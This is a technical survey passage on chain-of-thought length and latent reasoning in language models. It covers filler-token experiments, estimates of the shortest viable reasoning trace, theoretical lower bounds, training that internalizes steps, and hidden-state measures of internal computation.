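Some recent models benefit from filler text without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300, and dots or meaningless Latin text worked about as well. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gain.

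Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain several facts together. One example is to name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. The model has to find 37, then Nebraska, then goldenrod, without writing the first two answers. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions like this one.

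The Gemini figures are less reliable than the others because users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported. In the earlier arithmetic test, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, perhaps because more responses came with reasoning and were counted as wrong.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100. These five models show how much the effect varies.

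| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4%, 22.8% | 92.0%, 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

The type of filler matters too. Random-number filler lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt contained ten.

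Extra computation on the problem doesn't explain all of these gains. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so the model couldn't use those tokens to work on the problem, but the improvement remained. They suggest that the additional tokens may instead change how the model distributes its attention.

### What the network computes across the dots

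Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. One task was to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so it had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

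To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues applied activation patching. They took pairs of questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" that differed only in the fact to retrieve, and copied the stored vectors at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For this task at least, the hidden states at the dots carry information about the specific question and influence the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits this explanation.

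The gains varied widely even for one model. Dots or other simple filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% when it had to add a given number to one fact, but only from 21% to 24% when it had to add two facts. On short systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, but the result is what we would expect if dots widen a computation and written results deepen it.

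### Parallel work and dependent steps

The tasks' requirements may explain why these results differ. The network can look up two atomic numbers in parallel, using different dots for each. Consistent with this, Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain with the same number of facts.

But filler also helped on the equations and the three-hop questions, which are sequential. A short chain can still fit within the network's layers, and extra positions may give the network more chances to retrieve a fact and keep it available. Longer chains seem not to fit, since every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The number of hops alone doesn't set the limit, because Claude Opus 4.5 solved over 75% of four-hop questions when Greenblatt put lookup tables in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the problem. Finding an entry in a table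 probably takes fewer layers than recalling a fact.

Wang and Reid's padding was therefore unlikely to help. Grade-school word problems mostly consist of steps that need earlier results, and the concise trace already contained most of those results. Their models may also be unable to use filler, as Qwen3-235B mostly is on arithmetic. Training can give models this ability. For example, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, trained models to reason in fixed blocks of blank tokens.

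The filler experiments also differ from shortening a long trace because they add tokens to a model that would otherwise answer at once. In Greenblatt's tests, most of the gain came within the first 100 or so numbers, and much longer counts often lowered accuracy. A trace of several thousand tokens already has far more positions than that, so deleting "Okay, let me work through this carefully" should remove almost no useful computation. This is an inference, because none of these experiments removed padding from a long trace written by a model that benefits from filler.

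### Banning "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a model's hidden states depend on the correct answer at each point in a reasoning trace. The dependence peaked sharply at a few positions, often where the model was about to write "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Therefore". Preventing the model from writing these words lowered its accuracy substantially, while banning the same number of other tokens had little effect.

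*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Making "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words less likely saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500 and barely changed accuracy. The choice of words may explain part of the disagreement, since "So" and "Therefore" introduce conclusions and were not on this paper's list. Such lists can be very broad. The one in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also bans "check", "now" and "any", along with most tokens that contain a listed word.

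Neither result shows whether the forward pass on "Wait" itself matters, because banning the word may also remove the check that would have followed it. The ban's effect on accuracy depends on how often that check would have corrected an error.

### Which deletions are cosmetic?

A deletion is cosmetic for a given model and task if the model does just as well without the deleted text. When a deletion does harm, replacing the text with the same number of neutral tokens helps show why. A drop in accuracy after the replacement suggests that the lost content mattered, and a further drop when the neutral tokens are also removed suggests that the lost forward passes mattered too. For most of the models Wang and Reid tested, only the content mattered.

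By this standard, conversational openings in long traces are probably cosmetic, and descriptions of a calculation often are too if the equations remain. An intermediate result is cosmetic only if the network can compute it internally before the step that needs it. Models differ greatly in this ability. With no working and no filler, Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 92% of Baherwani and colleagues' four-digit multiplications, while GLM-4.7 correctly answered 32%. The same written partial products could therefore be redundant for Kimi K2.5 and essential for GLM-4.7.

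In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability that a model gave to the remaining reasoning and the answer. On GSM8K, pronouns and other references tended to be deleted early, while mathematical symbols were deleted last. When a weaker model supplied the probabilities, names of people and objects were deleted later and grammatical words earlier.

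The ranking also changed as the trace shrank, so a ranking calculated from the full trace predicted later deletions less well than one updated as tokens were deleted. This is because a token's value depends on what remains around it. For example, the long trace for 17 × 24 reaches 408 by two separate calculations. A model that can't multiply in its hidden states could still reach 408 if either calculation were deleted, but not if both were.

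## Is there a shortest reasoning that a problem allows?

A model can probably shorten the long trace for 17 × 24 to "340", "68" and "408" and still answer correctly, but it may fail if it cuts any more. The shortest trace with which a model still solves a problem is the model's floor for that problem.

Knowing the shortest reasoning with which a model can reliably solve a problem would help distinguish changed computation from shorter text. Above that minimum, a model can cut words or stop earlier without losing accuracy, so a shorter trace with the same accuracy reveals little. If the model still answers reliably with less reasoning than its former minimum, trimming can't be the explanation. Either the model has found a method it didn't use before, or it now computes in its hidden states what it used to write out. Establishing the second possibility requires evidence from inside the network.

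The argument depends on an accurate estimate of the shortest reasoning the problem allows. If researchers never tried a very terse notation, a model that learns one could get below their estimate by changing only its wording.

### A threshold for each question

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, estimated floors by asking for short answers in many ways. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 31 prompts for each of 1,500 mathematics questions. Some prompts asked for a different style, such as bullet points, abbreviated words or Chinese. Others limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for five of the prompts on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions.

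| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Only the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |

GPT-4o lost only 2 points of accuracy when it wrote ungrammatically and used two-thirds less text, while Llama lost 6. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length and found that nearly all the prompts lay on a single curve for each model and test. They concluded that the length of a trace matters far more than its style.

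To explain the curve, they proposed that each question has a token complexity, τ, and that a model answers correctly if its trace has at least τ tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer. They estimated τ as the cutoff that best separates a model's right and wrong answers across the 31 prompts. For one MATH-500 question, the cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the prompts fit the rule. On average, the best cutoff classified 90–97% of answers correctly, depending on the model and test.

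The rule fits partly because Lee and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same answers they then used to test it, and because a question that a model always or never solves fits the rule perfectly. A threshold in tokens also doesn't mean that the tokens themselves produce the correct answer. Lee and colleagues expect the rule to fail for 100 tokens of blank space, and Wang and Reid's padding experiments support this expectation. Length is probably a proxy for content, because a prompt that forces a very short answer also forces the model to leave out steps.

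### The lowest average length

If every question has a threshold, the cheapest way to answer a whole test is to write exactly τ tokens on each question the model can solve. The lowest possible average is therefore

T* = (1/n) × (sum of τ over the solvable questions),

where n is the number of questions in the test.

Suppose a test has three questions with thresholds of 20, 50 and 200 tokens, and a model normally writes 150, 200 and 400 tokens on them. Its average is 250, but the bound is (20 + 50 + 200) / 3 = 90, so its traces could be about 2.8 times shorter with no loss of accuracy. If the model could use only 30 tokens per question on average, or 90 in total, it would do best to solve the first two with 70 tokens and skip the third.

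Lee and colleagues compared this bound with what the models achieved when told to be concise. They summarize the achieved compression as 1.2–1.4 times and the possible compression as 3.2–11.2 times, though their detailed results have slightly wider ranges (1.16–1.47 and 2.61–11.16). The gap is largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, where it normally wrote 200 tokens and the estimated minimum was 18.

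This comparison understates what prompting can do, because "be concise" is a mild instruction. On MMLU-Pro, telling GPT-4o to drop grammar shortened its traces by a factor of 3.1, compared with 1.4 for "be concise" and an estimated limit of 4.8. The limit is also optimistic, because it allots zero tokens to questions the model never solves. If the 200-token question in the example were unsolvable, the limit would fall from 90 tokens to about 23, but in practice it isn't known in advance which questions to skip.

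The thresholds also differ between models. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (95% and 97%), but its average threshold was 42 tokens, compared with 18 for Sonnet. All these models normally wrote only a few hundred tokens, so the estimates may not apply to reasoning models that write thousands.

### Why parity needs a long trace

Prompting can show that a model failed with every short trace it tried, but not that all short traces would fail. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger claim for idealized networks with a fixed number of layers, in which each attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier tokens) reads exactly one position.

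One of their problems is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A simple trace keeps a running result, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. For the input 1011, the trace is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the number of 1s is odd. This trace uses one token per bit. Could a cleverer one be much shorter?

To compute parity correctly on every input, a network needs a trace that grows in proportion to the input. Amiri and colleagues show that an adversary can set a fraction of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on those bits. Each hidden state then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the input is. If the input has 10,000 bits, the trace has 10 tokens, and setting 50 more bits is enough to determine each token, then setting 500 more bits determines the whole trace and the answer. Thousands of bits are still free.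 Flipping one of them changes the true parity, but the network writes the same trace and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong on one of the two inputs.

The result isn't obvious, because some problems depend on every bit and still need no reasoning trace. For example, a single attention head can check whether all the bits are 1 by detecting whether any bit is 0.

Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for finding a median, for computing the middle digit of a product, and for deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links (reachability). The method taught in school for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, but they used a better method to construct a trace whose length grows only as N log N.

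They also trained small transformers on parity with up to 500 bits, using traces that contained only every second running result, every third, and so on. The networks succeeded when they wrote at least about every third result, so they could evidently do a few steps per token internally, but not many.

### A different idealization, a different floor

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different limit, on how much information can move through a network while it produces one token. In its bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, wherever the text is cut, the part after the cut receives only a few bits summarizing the part before it, plus a few individual tokens that it looks up.

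Parity is easy in this model. The summary needs only one bit, for whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so no trace is necessary. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard, because the summary would have to convey how many more, and the number of possibilities grows with the input. Some beginnings with different counts must therefore share a summary. With a suitable ending, the correct answers for two such beginnings differ, but the network gives the same answer to both. Looking up a few tokens doesn't help if the inputs are arranged so that those tokens are the same in both cases. Each token of a trace allows a few more lookups, but Tomlinson and colleagues proved that inputs can still be arranged this way unless the trace grows at least in proportion to the input.

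They proved similar bounds for reachability and for a number-matching problem. But a hard problem doesn't always need a trace as long as its input. If each entry in a table points to another entry, a network can follow a chain of 20 pointers by writing 20 tokens, whether the table has a hundred entries or a million.

The two idealizations therefore give different results for parity. Real attention heads can spread their attention over many positions, and real networks don't have exactly the information limits of the BAPO model, so neither proof determines the shortest reasoning an actual model needs.

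### What the bounds leave open

A linear bound describes how the necessary length grows with problem size, not the length itself. If a problem of size n takes at least n/10 tokens, a model that normally writes 50n could shorten its traces by a factor of 500 without violating the bound. The reduction of over 70% that Liu, Dong and colleagues achieved is compatible with all these theorems. The theorems also don't apply directly to tests like MATH-500, whose problems have no single measure of size. For the hard problems, the theorems do rule out a fixed token budget that works for inputs of every size, as Tomlinson and colleagues point out.

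Some bounds take effect only far beyond any practical input. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem on applying L functions in sequence, which guarantees that a network with L layers fails without a trace when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the dimension of each head, p is the number of bits of precision and n is the input size. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits of precision, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, n would have to be at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

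Networks can also solve small inputs without a trace, and deeper networks can solve larger ones. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a 60-element group in which the order of multiplication matters. Without a trace, networks with two, four and eight layers correctly tracked the product of about the first 8, 30 and 110 elements, respectively. He, Fan and colleagues conclude that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens, but this conclusion applies to inputs that keep growing. For 20 elements, the four-layer network needed no trace.

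Tomlinson and colleagues compared the theory with practice by giving GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro their three hard problems with up to 101 items. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the model's token use grew roughly in proportion to the input. This growth matches the bound, but a model that habitually works through items one by one would show the same growth even if the problem allowed shorter reasoning.

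Their experiment with word limits is a more direct test. They turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and let it write a fixed number of words before answering. On reachability and number matching, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on large inputs, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at 101 items. With this prompt, the model therefore seems to need between 100 and 200 words. At the same size, Gemini used 8,000–9,000 tokens on number matching and on comparing 1s with 0s, or more than 80 tokens per item. Models can therefore use far more text than the minimum, even on problems that provably need long traces.

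### Floors that move with training

A floor measured on one model may fall after further training. The floor is therefore unreliable as a property of the problem, but its fall is also the change to look for when applying the floor argument.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that training can remove the trace entirely for a version of parity that depends on only k of the input bits. Their training method deletes the written steps in ever larger chunks until the network computes the answer in its layers. The network needs log₂ k layers, so 16 relevant bits take four layers and 1,024 take ten. The result doesn't contradict Amiri and colleagues, because the number of layers grows with k.

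A network may also fail to learn a shorter trace that it could use. In the group task, He and colleagues trained some networks to write only some of the running products, and these performed at chance. Only networks that wrote one product per element succeeded. But four-layer networks had tracked about 30 elements without a trace when training supplied the correct product at every position, so they should have been able to combine two elements per token. The failure probably came from the training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, where they prove that the training signal for skipping steps weakens exponentially as the answer depends on more elements at once. To remedy this, they trained hidden states to match the missing steps, which made reasoning 54 times faster at similar accuracy.

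Training data can also affect how far reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) trained models on compressed traces from a stronger model. Accuracy stayed above 90% of its original level over a wide range of compression, then dropped sharply. The drop came with less compression in mathematics than in general tasks, and with more compression when the stronger model's original traces were long.

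Zeng and colleagues kept tightening the length target for two small models, and training collapsed once traces were about 1.6 times shorter than at the start. They interpret this as the point where a trace no longer has room for the necessary computation, and they expect it to vary with the task. But a model that runs out of room should fail on hard problems first while still solving easy ones, and these models fell to zero accuracy and repeated themselves until they hit the token cap. Two other models in the paper collapsed in a similar way under ordinary GRPO, with no pressure to be brief, so the cause may be unstable training. The paper's successful models also had traces up to 4.2 times shorter than the originals, although the researchers measured those with a higher token cap than they used in training.

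## Are the missing steps carried out in the hidden states?

When a model no longer writes a step it used to need, it may be carrying out that step in its hidden states. Some networks can do this. For example, the small transformers that He, Fan and colleagues trained tracked long products without writing anything. It is harder to show that a particular model has started to do this.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

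*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a method for training a model to internalize its reasoning. The model first learns to write full traces. The researchers then delete more and more tokens from the training traces, until the model has to answer immediately. For 17 × 24, it might learn to write "340, 68, 408", then "68, 408", and finally just "408".

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradually removing the written steps works very well on multiplication, which networks struggle to learn from questions and answers alone. Gradual removal probably helps because the network has to learn only one new thing at each stage. When "340" disappears, the network can already compute 17 × 20 and only has to do so without writing the result. Learning the whole product at once is harder because, as Li and colleagues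 proved, the training signal weakens as the answer depends on more elements at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues do, that gradual removal works for parity, which is computationally hard to learn directly. Their proof uses a simplified one-layer network.

Multiplication also has the advantage that its traces can follow the same layout for every problem, so deleting the first number always removes the same operation. Most reasoning has no such fixed layout. In a trace for a competition problem, for example, the hundredth token might be part of a sum or of the phrase "Let me reconsider".

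This may be why the method transfers poorly to harder problems. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (*When Internalization Fails*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using traces from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Gradually shortening the traces during training helped little. When they instead cut the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, the model compensated by writing more text afterward, so at least some of the missing work probably moved there. The best trade-off between accuracy and length came from training on the text that the larger models write after their reasoning. That text is usually a tidy solution with its main steps written out, so this result is closer to step selection than to internalization.

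### The same answer by a different route

Even when gradual removal succeeds, the network may not be carrying out the steps it used to write. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with counters. A counter modulo 5 starts at 0, adds each input and keeps the remainder after division by 5. For the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2, the written trace is 3, 2, 3, 0. A network could reproduce this trace internally by updating the count one input at a time, which takes about as many layers as there are inputs. It could instead add all the inputs to get 10 and take the remainder once.

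Several of their results suggest shortcuts of the second kind. For a fixed number of parameters, internalization succeeded more often in wide networks than in deep ones, although deep networks can carry out more steps in sequence. Counters modulo a prime number were the hardest to internalize. The network may be splitting the problem into parts, since a remainder modulo 30 follows from the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5, while a prime modulus can't be split this way. The amount of step-by-step work wouldn't explain the difficulty with primes, because a counter modulo 30 takes about as much work to write out as one modulo 31.

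The shortcuts were less reliable on inputs drawn from a different distribution, with unusually high or low totals. The networks' accuracy on these inputs fell as they internalized more of the trace. With 25 random inputs between 0 and 4, the total is usually between 36 and 64. A network that has only learned remainders for totals in this range may fail when the total is 90, whereas a network that writes out every count never has to handle a number above 8.

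Tsilivis and colleagues formally define internalization as producing the same output as the slower procedure on every input, in less time. Their definition places no condition on intermediate results, so a network that memorized a complete table of answers would qualify. Because the output must match on every input, the definition also excludes a network that does most of the steps but fails on unusual inputs.

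They also found that training on a fixed mixture of short and long traces can be enough, so a schedule of deletions may be unnecessary. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty also exposes a model to its own correct traces of different lengths, so it might cause some unintended internalization, but this is only a conjecture.

### Moving a hidden state into another run

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching to test what the hidden states of a written reasoning trace contain. They ran two models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, twice on each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for the answer alone. They saved the hidden states of every token in the written trace, at every second layer and the last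 layer. Then they copied one state at a time into the same layer of the direct-answer run, at the final position of the prompt, and let the model continue.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Questions for which at least one patch works | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average success of a single patch, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
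| Average success of a single patch, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Average success of a single patch, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

The recovery rates above 99% are less impressive than they look because a question counts as recovered if any patch works. With a trace of about 180 tokens and half of Llama's 32 layers, that allows nearly 3,000 attempts per question. The average success rate of a single patch is more informative, and it peaked at 32.7% in layer 17 of Llama and 35.3% in the last layer of Qwen. Llama's peak is far above its accuracy when answering directly, but patches from Qwen's early layers gained only about 5 points.

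Some patches may work only by disrupting the instruction to answer at once. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this by replacing the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Of these replacements, 20.7% still led to the correct answer, so most successful patches depend on what the state contains.

But the patched run can still read the question, so the state may only need to make the model start reasoning, not contain the answer. This seems to be what usually happened. A patched Llama was correct 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote mainly equations, and 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Multiplying the reported frequencies for each part of the trace by these success rates suggests that the model wrote some working before its answer in roughly five out of six successful cases.

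The position of the best tokens fits this explanation. Llama's patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. If the states mainly stored results worked out so far, patches from later in the trace should succeed more often. Patches from verbs succeeded much more often than patches from the numbers that go into a calculation (41.8% versus 13.2%). Some late states seem to hold an answer, since bare answers were correct more often after patches from the last quarter (15.3%) than from the first (9.1%).

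Like a probe, this kind of patching shows what information a state stores, but not whether the model uses it. Llama answered about 200 questions wrongly despite written reasoning. For all but six of them, patching some state from the failed trace into the other run produced the correct answer. The original run had computed that same state and still got the question wrong. To show that the model uses the state, researchers would have to change it in the original run and see whether the answer changes.

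### Directions built with the answer key

In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, obtained much shorter outputs. They patched states from three late layers on 25 tasks and labeled each state "recovering" if it led to the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. About 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. For each question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed states (c⁻) and computed a direction,

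d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same. They did this once per question, in layer 29 of Llama or layer 25 of Qwen.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46%, 1 token | 52%, 1 token |
| Written reasoning | 69%, 197 tokens | 77%, 245 tokens |
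| The question's own direction | 85%, 19 tokens | 86%, 19 tokens |
| Average direction for the task | 46%, 8 tokens | 50%, 15 tokens |

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that written reasoning is not the shortest way to reach this accuracy. The rotated models wrote a tenth as much and answered more questions correctly, but finding the directions requires knowing the correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, a state counts as recovering if it makes the model choose the right answer. Averaging such states could produce a direction that means little more than "yes". This could also explain why the directions gave higher accuracy than the traces they came from, and why steering the model toward the failed states alone lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

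The arithmetic tasks are more informative because the model has to produce a number. On GSM8K, the directions cut Llama's output from 179 tokens to 39 with about the same accuracy as written reasoning. But the model still wrote out calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71" and dropped only the surrounding prose. On these tasks, the result looks more like shorter wording than calculation moved into the hidden states.

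The directions contain something specific to each question. If they contained only an instruction to write brief equations, which would be the same for every problem, their average should have helped on arithmetic, but it rarely raised accuracy by more than a few points on any task. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a simple model to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt, and this brought no improvement. A hidden state that leads to the answer exists, but the network doesn't reach it without help. Researchers who know the answer could probably find a hidden state that makes a model output almost anything, so the existence of such a state is weak evidence that the model has done the reasoning internally.

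### How deep does each token go?

Another way to look for hidden reasoning is to measure how much work the network does on each token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) proposed the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the last layers.

They use the logit lens to read next-token probabilities from every layer. For token t and layer l, they then measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence D(t,l) between that layer's probabilities and the final layer's. The divergence is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 bit if they have nothing in common. The settling depth c(t) is the first layer at which the divergence falls to a threshold g or below. For a network with L layers and a trace of T tokens,

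DTR = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ ⌈ρL⌉) / T,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85. With the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b, a token therefore counts as deep if it settles in layer 31 or later. The settling depths in this example are invented.

| Token | Settles in layer | Deep? |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 22 | No |
| + | 14 | No |
| 68 | 25 | No |
| = | 9 | No |
| 408 | 33 | Yes |

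One of the five tokens is deep, so the ratio is 0.2. This pattern resembles an example from the paper, in which common words and formatting settled early, while results after "=" and final answers settled late. In that example, an answer settled earlier if it had already appeared in the text.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the ratio predicts accuracy, using eight combinations of model and effort setting on four tests of mathematics and science. They sampled 25 answers per question, sorted them into five groups by ratio, and correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687. Length had a correlation of −0.594 with accuracy, so using shortness as the predictor gives 0.594.

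The ratio's advantage over length depends on one model setting, gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where longer traces were more accurate on three of the four tests. Without that setting, shortness has an average correlation of 0.75 with accuracy and the ratio 0.68. In the ratio's favor, its correlation with accuracy stayed positive for this model when the effect of length reversed. But shortness predicted accuracy better than the ratio did in 12 of the 32 comparisons. Each correlation is also based on only five group averages, which makes it look stronger than it would be for single traces.

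The ratio was also useful for selecting good answers when computed from only the first 50 tokens of a trace. On AIME 2025, voting among the half of gpt-oss-120b's answers with the highest early ratios gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% when the ratio covered the whole trace. Fifty tokens seem unlikely to show how much reasoning a model will do over thousands, so the ratio may partly reflect how confidently or directly the model begins.

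The ratio has a more basic problem as a test of what shortening does, because it can rise when only the wording changes. Suppose the five tokens above originally followed "Okay, let me add", whose five tokens all settled early. The ratio would then have been 1 in 10. Cutting the phrase doubles it to 1 in 5, even though the network does exactly the same work on "340 + 68 = 408". A higher ratio after training is therefore expected whether the model has cut wording or internalized steps. It would be fairer to compare the same kind of token before and after training, such as the first appearance of each final answer.

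### How much do the hidden states change?

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured movement instead of settling depth. Their score, StALT, starts with the distance between the hidden states of neighboring tokens at each layer. It then takes a weighted average across layers and an ordinary average across tokens:

StALT = average over t of Σ W(t,l) × ‖h(t,l) − h(t−1,l)‖.

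Here h(t,l) is the hidden state for token t at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The weights W(t,l) add up to 1 for each token and are largest at the layers that change the token's hidden state most.

Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with token count by calculating how often a correct trace scores better than an incorrect one on each measure. Chance is 0.5. On token count, the shorter trace scores better.

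| Model | MATH-500: token count | MATH-500: StALT | GSM8K: token count | GSM8K: StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

StALT distinguishes correct from incorrect traces about as well as token count does for the Qwen models, and somewhat worse for the other two. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, it still distinguished them when the traces were of similar length, so it measures more than length.

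Neither Furuya and Tanimura nor Chen and colleagues measured a model before and after training with a length penalty. In the closest experiment, Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's traces and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly, traces became shorter overall, and StALT fell steadily, faster than length did. They interpret this as a shift from internal reasoning to memorized patterns, which is plausible because the model had trained on the solutions. But we can learn little from it about a model that is trained to be brief and then given new problems.

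Another of their experiments shows how such before-and-after comparisons can mislead. They gave Qwen3-4B increasing amounts of a worked solution in the prompt. StALT fell among correct answers and among incorrect ones, but the overall average recovered almost to its starting level once the prompt contained the full solution, because more answers were now correct and correct answers have higher scores. A comparison of a model before and after training would therefore have to separate correct from incorrect traces. It would also have to check that training had not changed the overall size of the hidden states, which affects StALT.

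Some measures of internal effort can hardly change. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that asking Qwen2.5-Math-7B for written steps raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 68.5% on a small part of GSM8K, while its "reasoning depth" rose only from 0.513 to 0.523 and its number of "reasoning hops" stayed at 7. They suggest that written steps help without deepening the computation. However, they define a hop as a layer where activity changes more than at three-quarters of the others, so a network with 28 layers always has seven hops. Most of the depth score is also fixed, because it includes the number of hops and the share of layers above the median, which is always about half.

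### Steering toward shorter traces

If concise reasoning has its own pattern of hidden states, pushing a model toward that pattern should shorten its traces. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, collected a verbose and a concise trace for each of 50 questions. They gave each trace to the model along with its question, recorded the hidden state at the last token in one layer, and averaged the differences:

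v = average of (concise state − verbose state).

While the model reasons, they add γv to the hidden state at every new token, where γ controls the strength of the push.

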